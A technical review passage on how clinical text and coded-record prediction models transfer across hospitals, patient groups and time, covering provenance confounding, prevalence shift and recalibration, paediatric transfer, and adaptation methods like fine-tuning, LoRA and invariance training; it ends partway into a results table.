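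A model that accepts longer input does not always perform much better. In *Identifying Risk Factors Associated With Lower Back Pain*, a long-text model pretrained on MIMIC-III did only 2% better than BlueBERT, a BERT model whose pretraining also included a large set of clinical notes and then local ones.

Some published scores are weak evidence of how models perform on long notes because researchers exclude those notes. Zhou and Miller chose summaries short enough to fit in the prompt. In the obstetrics study, the team removed MIMIC-III notes longer than 100 lines from the final comparison, which reduced the test set from 401 notes to 251.

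### When the source of a note becomes a false clue

Pooling notes from several departments gives a model more examples, but it can also teach the model to recognise where a note came from. If one department has more positive cases, the model can use that department's writing style to predict the label. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) calls this confounding by provenance.

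One study used 4,405 social history sections labelled for drug abuse. In sections from pain patients at the University of Washington, 41.1% were positive, compared with 19.8% in sections from MIMIC-III. About 74% of the positive sections came from Washington, but only 50% of the negative ones did. A model that could tell only which site a section came from, and always gave Washington the higher risk, would therefore have an AUC of .62 without using any information about drugs in the text. If the two sites' rates were reversed, the same model's AUC would fall to .37.

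The same thing can affect a model that uses the relevant text. Suppose a vague sentence about substance use is three times as common in positive sections as in negative ones at both sites. By Bayes' rule, a section with that sentence has a 68% chance of being positive if it comes from Washington and a 43% chance if it comes from MIMIC-III. With a threshold of 50%, the model's label would depend on the writing style around the sentence. This would be reasonable if the sites' different rates of positive sections reflected real differences between patients. But Ding and colleagues thought the rates probably reflected how each site had selected its notes, so they might not hold once the model was in use.

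The team measured the effect by training simple classifiers on samples in which 50% of Washington sections and 20% of MIMIC-III sections were positive. They then varied which site supplied the positive test sections while keeping the overall proportion of positive sections the same. For a classifier that used only which words were present, the area under the precision–recall curve ranged from .87 to .95. Adjusting for the source narrowed the range to .90 to .94. The adjusted classifier did slightly worse than the unadjusted one when more of the positive sections came from Washington, because the site was then a useful clue.

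Pretrained models have the same weakness. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (2023), the same group used the slope of a fitted line to measure how quickly scores fell as the link between site and label changed. When 72% of sections were positive, the slope was .013 with text representations from Llama 2, which made them only slightly more stable than a plain list of words, at .016. The slope was .028 with Sentence-BERT, a smaller pretrained model.

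The effect can be much larger when a model has to predict an outcome. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on data in which one source had four times the positive rate of the other, then reversed the ratio for the test. Accuracy on the group of notes a classifier handled worst was .83 for drug abuse but .37 for death in hospital, below the .50 expected from a coin toss. For death, the "source" was whether the patient had arrived through the emergency room or by another route, such as a referral. Notes usually state drug use directly, while a model predicting death has to rely on indirect signs, many of which the route of admission may influence. Death is also harder to predict, so the reversed ratio may not explain the whole difference.

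Dropping training notes until both sources had the same positive rate raised the two scores to .87 and .47. This worked at least as well as nearly all the more complicated methods Tan and colleagues tried, including training that removes site signals. They also found that accuracy under the original ratio was a poor predictor of accuracy after the reversal.

A department can start checking for this problem before it trains a model. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) recommends counting the labels from each source, checking how well the source alone predicts the label, and scoring the model separately within each source. For example, a hospital building a model to find discussions about end-of-life care might combine palliative care notes, where such discussions are common, with emergency admission notes, where they are rare. If the model scores high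 on the combined notes but much lower within each group, it has probably learned to recognise palliative care notes. Scoring within each group requires both kinds of label in each group. If every positive note came from palliative care and every negative one from emergency admissions, the hospital would have to label more notes to find out what the model had learned.

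## Failures from differences in patients, outcomes and time

A transferred model can fail even when the new department's notes look much like the ones it learned from. The patients may be older or sicker, the outcome may be rarer, or treatment may have changed since doctors wrote the training notes. Models that predict events are the most likely to fail this way, because their predictions are based on what happened to earlier patients.

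### One model at four New York hospitals

Rahman and colleagues looked for such failures in ClinicLLM, the readmission model they built from NYUTron's pretrained weights. They fine-tuned the whole network on 161,773 admission notes from four New York hospitals. Predicting readmission from these notes gives a hospital more time to plan, but the model can't use information from later in the stay.

The fine-tuning notes date from December 2012 to June 2021. The team tested the model on a random sample of other notes from the same period, and on notes about new patients from July to December 2021. On the later notes, the AUC was 73.6% overall, 74.6% at the largest hospital, 73.0% and 69.9% at the next two, and 51.2% at the smallest, which is barely better than chance.

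The smallest hospital supplied only 3,451 of the fine-tuning notes. But the hospital that scored 69.9% supplied only 4,502, so a shortage of local notes can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliar wording is an unlikely cause, since the model's perplexity on the later notes was about the same at all four hospitals.

The smallest hospital's score of 51.2% is also imprecise. The study's totals imply that the later test set held about 20,600 notes. If the hospital supplied 2% of them, as it did of the fine-tuning notes, its score comes from about 440 notes and 60 readmissions. The 95% interval would then be about eight points either way, and even a score at the top of that range would be poor.

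The next table shows results by patient group, again on the later notes. The second column shows the number of notes used for fine-tuning, not testing.

| Group | Fine-tuning notes | Readmission rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 24,147 | 4.5% | 75.2% |
| 18–35 | 16,707 | 8.5% | 80.8% |
| 35–60 | 40,937 | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Over 60 | 79,858 | 20.0% | 64.8% |
| Lowest comorbidity | 110,258 | 9.4% | 74.8% |
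| Moderate comorbidity | 21,830 | 20.3% | 66.9% |
| High comorbidity | 25,160 | 27.1% | 61.4% |
| Most severe comorbidity | 4,525 | 33.0% | 58.1% |
| Private insurance | 105,328 | 11.2% | 76.4% |
| Government insurance | 54,705 | 20.3% | 65.2% |
| Self-pay | 1,257 | 6.3% | 77.8% |
| Other insurance | 483 | 16.8% | 64.0% |
| White | 89,273 | 14.4% | 72.7% |
| Black | 19,207 | 15.8% | 71.7% |
| Asian | 16,592 | 23.0% | 76.6% |
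| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1,068 | 7.2% | 81.3% |
| Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander | 704 | 9.2% | 57.8% |
| Race unknown | 34,929 | 14.0% | 75.1% |

The model did worst on the oldest patients and those with the most comorbidity, meaning the burden of chronic disease, scored from diagnosis codes. Patients over 60 supplied about half the fine-tuning notes, so a lack of training data does not explain the poor results for the oldest patients.

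The highest and lowest scores by race come from the two smallest groups. If the test set had the same mix of patients as the fine-tuning set, it included about 90 notes on Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, with about eight readmissions. The 95% interval for their AUC of 57.8% would then run from roughly 36% to 79%, which is too imprecise to be of much use to a hospital. Rahman and colleagues also list Black patients among the groups with poorer results, but the gap between Black and white patients is only one point, and the uncertainty for Black patients alone is about three points either way.

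The gap between government and private insurance is much larger, at 11 points, and both groups are big. However, government insurance includes Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so the age difference may explain part of this gap too. The published results treat each characteristic separately, so they can't show whether patients on government insurance get worse predictions than privately insured patients of the same age. The self-pay and "other" groups probably had about 160 and 60 test notes, too few for a useful comparison.

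### Why AUC can fall when patients are alike

A low AUC within a group doesn't necessarily mean the model is less accurate about each patient in it. Telling groups of patients apart can raise a model's overall AUC, as with NYUTron's results by department. Almost any model will give an 80-year-old with heart failure a higher risk than a healthy 25-year-old. An AUC calculated only among patients over 60 leaves out these easy comparisons.

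The table shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model used only the age band from a patient's note and predicted the readmission rate of that band. Its AUC would be about 63% across all patients, but 50% within any one band, because everyone in the band would get the same predicted risk. A model that used only the comorbidity level would have an AUC of about 64% overall and 50% within each level.

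Neeley, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TEDDY*, guarded against this when they tested a model that predicts children's future diagnoses. The model uses diagnosis codes, not notes, but has the same problem. If researchers score endometriosis predictions against a mixed group of patients, most of whom are male, a model can do well just by recognising sex. The team therefore compared each child who developed a condition with children of the same sex and similar age. Under this stricter test, the median AUC over 797 conditions was 72.0%.

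A model can rank patients well even within a narrow group if their risk varies enough. Among age groups, ClinicLLM had its highest AUC in adults aged 18 to 35. Most young adults are healthy, so the few with a serious illness stand out. Patients with severe comorbidity are harder to rank because nearly all of them have several reasons to return to hospital.

The ranking will be weak for a geriatric ward whatever the cause, but the ward's best response depends on why it is weak. If the notes contain little that separates patients who return from those who don't, labelling more notes won't help much. The ward might do better to add other information, such as whether the patient lives alone.

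Relative to the readmission rate, the area under the precision–recall curve was lower in sicker patients, as was the AUC. The unadjusted area rose from 24.5% for patients with the lowest comorbidity to 43.3% for those with the most severe, which Rahman and colleagues took to mean that the model was comparatively better at finding true readmissions among sicker patients. But a random ranking scores about the same as the readmission rate on this measure, so it would also score higher in a sicker group. The model's score was 2.6 times the readmission rate in the lowest group and only 1.3 times the rate in the most severe one.

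### Performance on later notes

At the smallest hospital, ClinicLLM's AUC was 70.9% on the random sample from the fine-tuning period and 51.2% on the later notes. Testing only on the random sample would have made the model look usable. If both test sets had about 430 notes from this hospital, chance could explain a difference of around ten points but is very unlikely to explain one of twenty. The drop was much smaller elsewhere. AUC fell from 71.2% to 69.9% at the second-smallest hospital and from 76.9% to 73.6% overall.

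NYUTron's results follow the same pattern. Jiang and colleagues reported an AUC of 84.1% on a random test set from January 2011 to May 2021, 80.2% on a temporal test set from June to December 2021, and 78.7% in the live trial from January to April 2022. They also found that performance fluctuated from month to month, so the last 1.5-point drop may not be part of a trend.

These test sets differ in their patients as well as in time. ClinicLLM's later notes all came from new patients, while the random sample could include patients who also had notes in the fine-tuning set. The study had 222,824 notes from 170,191 patients, so many patients had more than one. Text copied between admissions could therefore have raised the model's score on the random sample. The pretraining notes, which run to 2020, could have included some of these patients too.

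The fall from 70.9% to 51.2% may therefore reflect both changes at the hospital and a drop in the share of patients whose records were in the training data. Testing the model on new patients from the earlier period would separate the two effects. The later result is the better guide for a department adopting a model from elsewhere, since nearly all of the department's patients will be new to the model.

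### How a rarer outcome affects a model's alarms

NYUTron's live trial shows what can happen when a model moves to a department where the outcome is less common. In the trial, software ran the model on each discharge note as soon as a doctor signed it. The trial measured how accurate the predictions were, but not whether acting on them helped patients.

Patients returned within 30 days after 3,271 of the 29,286 discharges (11.2%). NYUTron correctly flagged 2,692 of these, a recall of 82.3%. Its precision was 20.6%, so it must have flagged about 13,100 discharges in total, or 45% of all discharges. About 10,400 of these flags were false, a false positive rate of about 40% among the 26,015 discharges without a readmission.

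Precision depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the share of patients who have the outcome, π:

precision = rπ ÷ [rπ + f(1 − π)]

Under label shift, r and f stay the same at a given threshold and only π changes. The table applies the trial's error rates to departments with different readmission rates.

| Readmission rate | Readmissions caught per 1,000 discharges | False alarms per 1,000 discharges | Precision |
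|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 391 | 4% |
| 5% | 41 | 379 | 10% |
| 11.2% (the trial) | 92 | 355 | 21% |
| 20% | 165 | 319 | 34% |

At a readmission rate of 5%, staff would get slightly fewer alarms than in the trial, but only one in ten would be correct instead of one in five. The AUC would not change. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) argues that, for medical images, accuracy and F1 describe a model's performance only at the prevalence in the test data. A department comparing published scores therefore needs to know how common the outcome was in each test set.

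In practice, r and f will probably change too. After the trial, physicians reviewed 100 of the readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted. They took 20 from each of the five largest departments, the ten with the highest predicted risks and the ten with the lowest. The average predicted risk was 82.1% for planned readmissions and 31.9% for the 61 unplanned ones. Planned readmissions are probably easier to predict because the discharge note often mentions them. A department with few of them would therefore have a lower recall than the trial's 82.3%, as well as a lower base rate, and the table would be too optimistic for it.

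The ClinicLLM results support the same conclusion. Patients over 60 have a higher readmission rate, which should raise precision, but the model is also worse at telling which of them will be readmitted. The formula accounts only for the higher readmission rate.

### Correcting for a known rate

If the outcome's frequency is the only thing that has changed, a department can correct the predicted risks with Bayes' rule and doesn't need to train a new model, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains. As in the earlier example of New York and Boston, it multiplies the predicted odds by the ratio of the two base odds. For a move from 11.2% to 5%, the multiplier is

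(0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.112/0.888) ≈ 0.42

so a predicted risk of 7% becomes 3.1%.

The correction makes the risks more realistic but leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. NYUTron's alarm threshold was 7%. A department that lowered it to 3.1% after the correction would get the same alarms, still with a precision of about 10%. Keeping the threshold at 7% would be equivalent to raising the original threshold to about 15%, so the model would raise fewer alarms but miss more readmissions. The right threshold depends on what an alarm leads to. A follow-up phone call may be worth making for a patient with a 3% risk of readmission, while keeping that patient in hospital for another day may not be.

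The correction also assumes that the model was already well calibrated. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that the correction leaves any error in the log odds unchanged. Suppose a model predicts 30% for patients whose true risk is 20%. With the multiplier of 0.42, it would still overestimate risk, predicting about 15% for patients whose true risk is now about 9.5%.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a correction that adds one constant to the log odds of every prediction, chosen so that the average predicted risk in a small labelled local sample equals the observed outcome rate. This corrects risks that are too high or too low on average, but not a model that overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If 5 of 100 patients have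 the outcome, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%. A count from several years of administrative records is usually better, where one exists.

That count has to use the same definition of the outcome as the model's labels. Jiang and colleagues found a readmission rate of 6% in MIMIC-III. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.6% among adults in MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same Boston hospital. The two databases cover different years and kinds of patients, but the tenfold gap probably comes more from how each team selected admissions and counted returns. Correcting with the wrong figure would do more harm than making no correction.

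When nobody has counted the outcome, a department can try to estimate its frequency from unlabelled notes. *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* (2021) summarises a method that works under label shift. In its simplest form, it uses the share of patients who trigger an alarm, a:

π = (a − f) ÷ (r − f)

If NYUTron raised alarms for 42% of discharges in a new department, the trial's error rates would imply a readmission rate of about 5%. Small errors can change this estimate a lot because the model raises so many false alarms. With 1,000 notes, chance alone could shift the share of alarms by three percentage points either way, and the estimated readmission rate by about seven. If the false positive rate in the new department were 42% instead of 40%, the estimate would be zero. The method should work much better for models that extract facts stated in the notes, where r is often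 close to 1 and f close to 0.

A related method estimates the new rate from the predicted probabilities themselves. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), its estimates got worse as calibration worsened, but they were still much closer to the true rate than the old rate was.

### Moving models between adults and children

Transfer to paediatric departments is hard because the patients, the outcomes and the meaning of the same finding can all change together. A heart rate that is normal for a baby would be alarming in an adult. Some conditions, such as complications of premature birth, have no adult counterpart. Neeley and colleagues report that the developers of Curiosity, a large model trained on coded records, excluded children entirely because they thought paediatric care differed too much.

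The most direct test with free text is in *Improving Pediatric Emergency Department Triage with Modality Dropout* (Yang and Mitr, 2026), which trained models on adults' emergency visits to predict how urgently a patient needs care, on a five-level scale. One model was Clinical BERT, fine-tuned on the chief complaint, a brief reason for the visit that was at most 16 tokens long. A second model used vital signs and other structured data, and a third combined the predictions of the first two. The scores below are weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the recorded level beyond chance and penalise large errors more than small ones.

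| Information used | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | .538 | .287 |
| Vital signs and other structured data | .424 | .302 |
| Both | .633 | .331 |

The text model lost nearly half its score when applied to children, a larger drop than the structured model's. Yang and Mitr had expected text to be especially useful for children, because normal vital signs vary so much with age. But the same complaint can mean different things at different ages. A fever in a newborn needs urgent investigation, while in a healthy adult it often doesn't. Randomly hiding one type of information during training raised the combined model's score in children only from .331 to .351.

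Age may not account for the whole loss. About 93% of the visits came from MIMIC-IV, whose patients are overwhelmingly adults, and the rest from a national survey of American emergency departments. Most of the 5,581 children's visits were therefore probably from the survey, so the hospitals and the way staff recorded complaints changed along with patients' ages. The results within the children's group are better evidence that age matters. The combined model's accuracy rose with age, to 59.4% among those aged 13 to 17. The complaint was much less useful than the vital signs for infants and toddlers, but more useful than them for teenagers.

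The poor results in earlier tests on neonatal summaries and notes from a children's heart clinic have a similar weakness, because these notes also differed from the adult notes in their labels or annotators. Children's notes are not always hard for a model that has trained on some. ClinicLLM's fine-tuning set included 24,147 notes on patients under 18, and its AUC for these patients was 75.2%, slightly above its overall score.

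The remaining evidence comes from coded records and other structured data, not clinical notes. It can show whether patterns of illness carry over between adults and children, but not whether a model can interpret a paediatrician's notes.

In *Combining adult with pediatric patient data*, Sabharwal, Hurst and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether a patient would need intensive care or a ventilator after planned surgery. All the operations took place at a single health system, Duke, which avoided a change of hospital. The team trained one set of models on 1,815 children's operations and another on 27,182 operations on patients of all ages, then tested both on 894 other children's operations.

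| Model | Outcome | AUC, trained on children | AUC, trained on all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Intensive care | .945 | .942 |
| Random forest | Ventilator | .851 | .862 |
| Regression | Intensive care | .930 | .911 |
| Regression | Ventilator | .860 | .821 |

Adding adults made no significant difference to the random forests, but it made the regression models significantly worse. A random forest can learn that a risk factor matters at one age and not at another, while an ordinary regression gives each factor the same weight at every age. When the team let the regression weights vary with age, the gap narrowed. A linear classifier on top of a frozen language model could have the same problem, unless the language model represents a finding differently for patients of different ages.

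The random forests trained on children and on all ages had equal AUCs, but their alarms were not equally useful. Children needed a ventilator after 8.6% of operations and adults after 3.5%. The team set the forests' high-risk threshold so that half the patients above it should need a ventilator. Among children in the test who were above the threshold, 46% needed one when the model was trained on children and 36% when it was trained on all ages. A threshold chosen on a mostly adult population can therefore be wrong for children even when the model ranks them as well as one trained only on children.

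Guo and colleagues tested pretraining across a much larger gap. They pretrained one model on coded records from Boston adults (MIMIC-IV) and another on those from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on local labels for eight outcomes, including death in hospital and abnormal blood results. They did the same with a public model from Stanford, pretrained on records from both adults and children. The table shows the average AUC over the eight outcomes.

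| Model | Toronto children | Boston adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained at the same hospital | .899 | .848 |
| Pretrained at Stanford, all ages | .880 | .828 |
| Pretrained at the other of the two hospitals | .851 | .782 |
| No pretraining, trained on all local labels | .855 | .807 |

Performance fell by about five points when a model moved from Boston adults to Toronto children, and by about seven in the reverse direction. In both directions, the transferred model did no better than a conventional model trained only on local labels. The Stanford model kept most of the benefit of pretraining at both hospitals. Its records included both age groups, which may have helped, but they also covered more patients (2.57 million) than those of either other model. Country, hospital and coding habits also changed with each move, so the drops can't be attributed to age alone.

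The size of the loss depended on the outcome. For predicting very high potassium in children, the Boston model scored .716 and the Toronto model .848, but for very low sodium both scored .936. The sodium result is weak because only 92 children in the whole Toronto dataset had very low sodium, and the test set included about 15% of patients.

The rate of death in hospital also differed, at 0.6% of admissions in Toronto and 3.6% in Boston. Local labels let each classifier learn the local rate, but a complete model moved from Boston to Toronto without correction would probably have predicted far too many deaths among the children.

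Lemmon, Guo and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Self-supervised machine learning using adult inpatient data produces effective models*, again without using notes. Over 11 outcomes in children, a model pretrained on adult inpatients had an average AUC of .902, compared with .868 for logistic regression models trained on children, a statistically significant difference. However, the models differed in type as well as in the patients they were trained on. The result shows that a children's hospital may do better with a good adult model than with a simple one of its own, but a model pretrained on children might have scored higher than either.

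## Methods for adapting a model to a new site

A department can try to adapt a model trained elsewhere if it does badly there. Most methods need labelled local notes, but continued pretraining uses unlabelled ones. Invariance training needs no local data, only labelled records from several other hospitals.

| Method | Local labels | Local unlabelled notes | What else it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
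| Full fine-tuning | Yes | No | The model's weights | Every weight |
| Low-rank adaptation | Yes | No | The model's weights | A small set of added weights |
| New classifier on a frozen encoder | Yes | No | The encoder's output | The classifier only |
| Continued pretraining | Only for the task afterwards | Yes | The model's weights | Every weight |
| Adding other hospitals' labels | Few or none | No | The weights and the other hospitals' notes | Every weight |
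| Invariance training | No | No | Labelled records from several hospitals | Every weight |

### Fine-tuning in Manhattan and Brooklyn

Jiang and colleagues tested local fine-tuning in the NYUTron experiment that crossed Manhattan and Brooklyn for pretraining, fine-tuning and testing.

| Data | Manhattan | Brooklyn |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled notes | 4.34 million | 1.34 million |
| Words in those notes | 2.38 billion | 1.10 billion |
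| Labelled discharge notes, including test notes | 296,519 | 113,275 |

The experiment compared local labels with labels from the other hospital, using three pretrained models and two test hospitals. Local labels gave the higher AUC in all six comparisons.

The Brooklyn results are more informative because Brooklyn's own labels worked better there even though it had less than half as many as Manhattan. In Manhattan, the local labels could have worked better simply because there were more of them.

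Differences in note length between the two hospitals may be part of the reason. Going by the dataset totals, a labelled discharge note averaged about 860 words in Manhattan and 1,260 in Brooklyn. NYUTron's 512-token limit therefore cut off more of a typical Brooklyn note, and a model fine-tuned in Manhattan may have relied on details that Brooklyn doctors put further down. The patients also differed, so note length is only one possible explanation.

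The model pretrained on all four hospitals did best at both sites. It had the most text and the most varied text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of amount and variety. But pretraining it took 24 graphics cards three weeks, or about 12,000 card-hours, while one fine-tuning run took eight cards six hours, or 48 card-hours.

Even the Brooklyn set is very large for a single department. The experiment shows that about 100,000 local labels can beat a larger set from a nearby hospital, but a few hundred might not.

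### From New York to Boston

The same team also fine-tuned NYUTron and the BioBERT-based version of Clinical BERT on readmission labels from MIMIC-III. The table gives the median AUC of five runs.

| Labelled Boston notes | NYUTron | Clinical BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57.2% | 53.6% |
| 10,000 | 65.6% | 59.1% |
| 42,180 | 67.0% | 63.2% |

With 100 labels, NYUTron and Clinical BERT scored about the same. With more labels, NYUTron scored higher, even though Clinical BERT was pretrained on notes from MIMIC-III, probably including many of the test notes. This suggests that when a department chooses a starting model, having a larger and more varied set of pretraining notes, as NYUTron did, can matter more than having notes that match the target hospital.

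Both models perform poorly with few labels. At a readmission rate of 6%, 1,000 notes contain only about 60 readmissions, and an AUC of 57% is too low to be of much use. A department with so few labels needs another source of information about the task.

Labels from another hospital can sometimes substitute for local ones. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Lang1 to predict readmission and tested it on Boston notes from MIMIC-III. Its AUC was only 1.2 points lower when they fine-tuned it on New York notes instead of Boston ones, but the New York set was about ten times as large. The Boston test set had about 7,900 notes and 475 readmissions, so each AUC is uncertain by roughly three points either way, and the true gap could be somewhat larger or close to zero.

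The team reports a similar pattern for death in hospital and length of stay, but that evidence is weaker because the Boston dataset for those tasks had only 5,658 notes. A tenth of the notes formed the test set, and about 60 of the test patients had died.

Labels for a different outcome can help too. Fine-tuning Lang1 on readmission alone also improved its predictions on the other four New York tasks, which included death in hospital and insurance denial. Sometimes the benefit went only one way. For example, labels for death improved predictions of length of stay, but labels for length of stay did not improve predictions of death. A department with few labels for the outcome it cares about could fine-tune first on one that the hospital already tracks, but it would have to test whether that helps.

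Fine-tuning one model on all five tasks together lowered Lang1's score by 0.4 points compared with fine-tuning a separate model for each task. The same change lowered the score of a general model of the same size by 10.4 points, so joint fine-tuning seems to depend on clinical pretraining.

### Local, pooled and borrowed notes

Results for ClinicLLM suggest that a department should not simply use the largest set of labels it can find, although Lang1's result might seem to support doing so. Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of fine-tuning ClinicLLM for the same four New York hospitals. The table gives AUC on later notes from new patients.

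| Notes used for fine-tuning | Largest hospital | Second | Third | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four hospitals together | 74.6% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 51.2% |
| The hospital's own notes | 74.0% | 73.2% | 71.6% | 57.2% |
| Notes selected for similarity | – | – | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| Separate groups of similar notes | 70.0% | 66.5% | 70.3% | 50.5% |

The paper reports that local fine-tuning improved AUC by up to 11.74%. This is a relative change, from 51.20 to 57.21, so the absolute gain is about six points. The resulting model is still not much better than guessing, and the test set is so small that chance could account for much of the gain.

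The local models might have performed better with training settings chosen for small datasets. The team chose the settings for the pooled data and reused them for each hospital. With batches of 32 notes and nine passes through the data, the pooled model received about 45,500 updates, but the smallest hospital's model received only about 970.

Local fine-tuning had a clearer effect on calibration at three of the hospitals. The team measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk when patients are grouped by predicted risk. At the third hospital this error fell from .27 to .08, while AUC rose by less than two points. An average gap of 27 percentage points is very large for a hospital where about 10% of patients return, so the calibration gain matters more than the AUC gain to anyone using the predicted risks. At the smallest hospital the error fell from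 .42 to .22, which is still too high. Correcting the pooled model's predicted risks might have achieved part of this improvement without fine-tuning, but the comparison did not include that option.

To borrow notes, the team used the pretrained model to turn every note into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. It then searched the other hospitals' notes for ones that resembled those of the two smaller hospitals. The cut-off was the average similarity between notes about the same patient on different visits. This seemingly strict cut-off still selected 103,657 notes for one hospital and 107,286 for the other, about two-thirds of the pooled set. Notes written on admission probably share so much standard language that most look alike by this measure.

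On a random sample from the same period as the training notes, borrowing raised AUC from 71.2% to 75.1% at the third hospital and from 70.9% to 74.8% at the smallest. On later notes from new patients, it lowered AUC by two points at the third hospital and one point at the smallest. A department that tested only on the random sample would have adopted a method that made its predictions for new patients slightly worse. Because the method searches for notes as alike as two visits by one patient, it might favour patients who also had notes in the training data, which would explain why the gain disappeared with new patients.

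For the last strategy, the team sorted notes into four groups by similarity and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The groups differed mainly in the patients' age, their number of chronic illnesses and the length of the notes. AUC fell at every hospital except the third, but part of the drop may come from the scoring. The team calculated the metrics within each group and averaged them, which leaves out the easy comparisons between patients in different groups and makes the results not quite comparable with the other strategies' scores.

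All the local models started from the pretrained weights. The study did not fine-tune the pooled model further on one hospital's notes, which is what a small department would most naturally want to do.

### Updating only a few weights

Training only a classifier on top of a frozen encoder takes little computation, because the department can run each note through the encoder once, save the output and train classifiers on it with an ordinary computer.

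A frozen encoder is probably a better choice for questions about a whole note than for questions about a particular phrase. In the eye clinic, where the model had to interpret particular phrases, frozen encoders scored about 11 points below fully fine-tuned ones, even after continued pretraining on local notes. Chaturvedi's team found that a frozen BERT was enough to detect common diagnoses in discharge notes with 600 labels.

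Low-rank adaptation, usually called LoRA, is a compromise. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA keeps each original matrix W fixed and adds a correction made of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two small matrices, B and A, to a pretrained weight matrix W. In a model of BERT's size, a typical W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the two together have 12,288 weights, about 2% as many. B starts out filled with zeros, so the adapted model initially gives the same output as the original. Training then changes only B and A.

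A team that adapts two matrices in each of BERT's 12 layers trains about 295,000 weights instead of 109 million. With 300 labels, that is still about a thousand weights per label, so the model can still memorise its examples. The team therefore still needs to stop training early and check the model on held-out notes.

The memory saving from LoRA is more certain. Ordinary fine-tuning stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains. For a model with 70 billion weights, these would take about 840 gigabytes at the usual 32-bit precision, more than the 640 gigabytes on the eight graphics cards that the Lang1 team used for fine-tuning. The team therefore used LoRA for its general model of that size and full fine-tuning for the smaller ones.

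| Model | Fine-tuning | Average AUC over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lang1, 1 billion parameters | Full | 85.2% |
| General model, 70 billion parameters | LoRA | 80.5% |
| General model, 1 billion parameters | Full | 72.4% |

LoRA let the team adapt a model that it could not otherwise have fine-tuned on that equipment. The adapted model did much better than the small general model but still scored almost five points below Lang1. Because the models differ in size and pretraining as well as fine-tuning method, the table can't show whether LoRA itself reduces accuracy. The training sets were also far larger than a department would have.

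### Shared models built on coded records

Studies of coded records, which list events such as diagnoses, prescriptions and blood tests, give better evidence on how much local data a shared model can save. Guo and colleagues, who tested frozen models on Toronto children and Boston adults, also continued pretraining the public Stanford model on each hospital's records. Its average AUC rose from .880 to .901 in Toronto and from .828 to .848 in Boston, about the same as models pretrained from scratch at each hospital. Continued pretraining on Toronto records also raised the Boston model's average on Toronto children from .851 to .886, close to the .899 of the model pretrained in Toronto.

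The team also tested very small training sets, from 2 to 1,024 labelled patients, repeating the test 20 times at each size. After continued pretraining, the Stanford model needed only 128 labels to match the average AUC of a conventional model trained on all the local labels, over 100 times as many.

That figure makes the task look easier than it would be for a small department. Where possible, the 128 patients included 64 who had the outcome and 64 who did not. Only 0.6% of the Toronto patients died in hospital, so finding 64 deaths would mean going through about 11,000 admissions. The team also used the full validation sets, 15% of the patients, to choose the classifier's settings, assuming that hospitals would have larger labelled sets for evaluation. A department with 128 labels in total would have to use some of them to choose the settings.

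The shared model also reduced the number of local records needed for pretraining. In Toronto, continued pretraining on 10% of the patients did about as well as pretraining from scratch on all of them, and in Boston it took 40%. Those subsets still contained roughly 100,000 patients at each hospital, more than a single ward will have. For a hospital with very few records, the Stanford model without any adaptation was better than one pretrained locally.

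Before using a shared model trained on coded records, a hospital has to translate its codes into a common format, which a text model does not require. The model also ignores any code outside its fixed vocabulary. As a result, the Stanford model processed 51% fewer events in Toronto than the locally pretrained model did, and 31% fewer in Boston. It still performed well, perhaps because the missing codes were rare or duplicated information found elsewhere in the record.

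Converting the codes to plain text avoids relying on a fixed vocabulary. *LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models*, a news report, describes a test in which a general-purpose model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, matched the Stanford model on Stanford records when all the training examples were available. This is a good result for the general-purpose model, because the Stanford model was being tested on records from its own hospital. But it doesn't show which model would do better with only 100 labelled examples.

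### Training a model to ignore the hospital

Invariance training is meant to remove hospital-specific patterns from what a model learns, so that it needs no fine-tuning or other adaptation at a new site. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, assume that a record reflects both the patient's physical state and the hospital's habits, such as which tests its doctors order, but that only the physical state affects the outcome.

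Their model has an encoder and a classifier that predicts the outcome. A second classifier tries to identify the hospital from the encoder's output. Training adjusts the encoder and the outcome classifier to minimise

L(outcome) − λ L(hospital) + γ R

L(outcome) is the error in predicting the outcome. L(hospital) is the second classifier's error, and the minus sign means the encoder improves its score by making the hospital harder to identify. Training alternates between the encoder and the second classifier, so the second classifier keeps improving at finding whatever clues remain.

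To compute R, the method first finds the linear classifier that best predicts the outcome from the encoder's output at each hospital. R is the sum of the squared differences between these classifiers, so it is small when the same classifier works at every hospital. λ and γ set the weights of the two added terms.

Zhang and Li trained models at three hospital systems and tested how well they predicted death in hospital, readmission and sudden deterioration at a fourth. All the models had the same encoder design and about 40 million parameters.

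| Training method | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, new hospital | Calibration error, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on hidden events, then fine-tuning | .861 | .812 | .061 |
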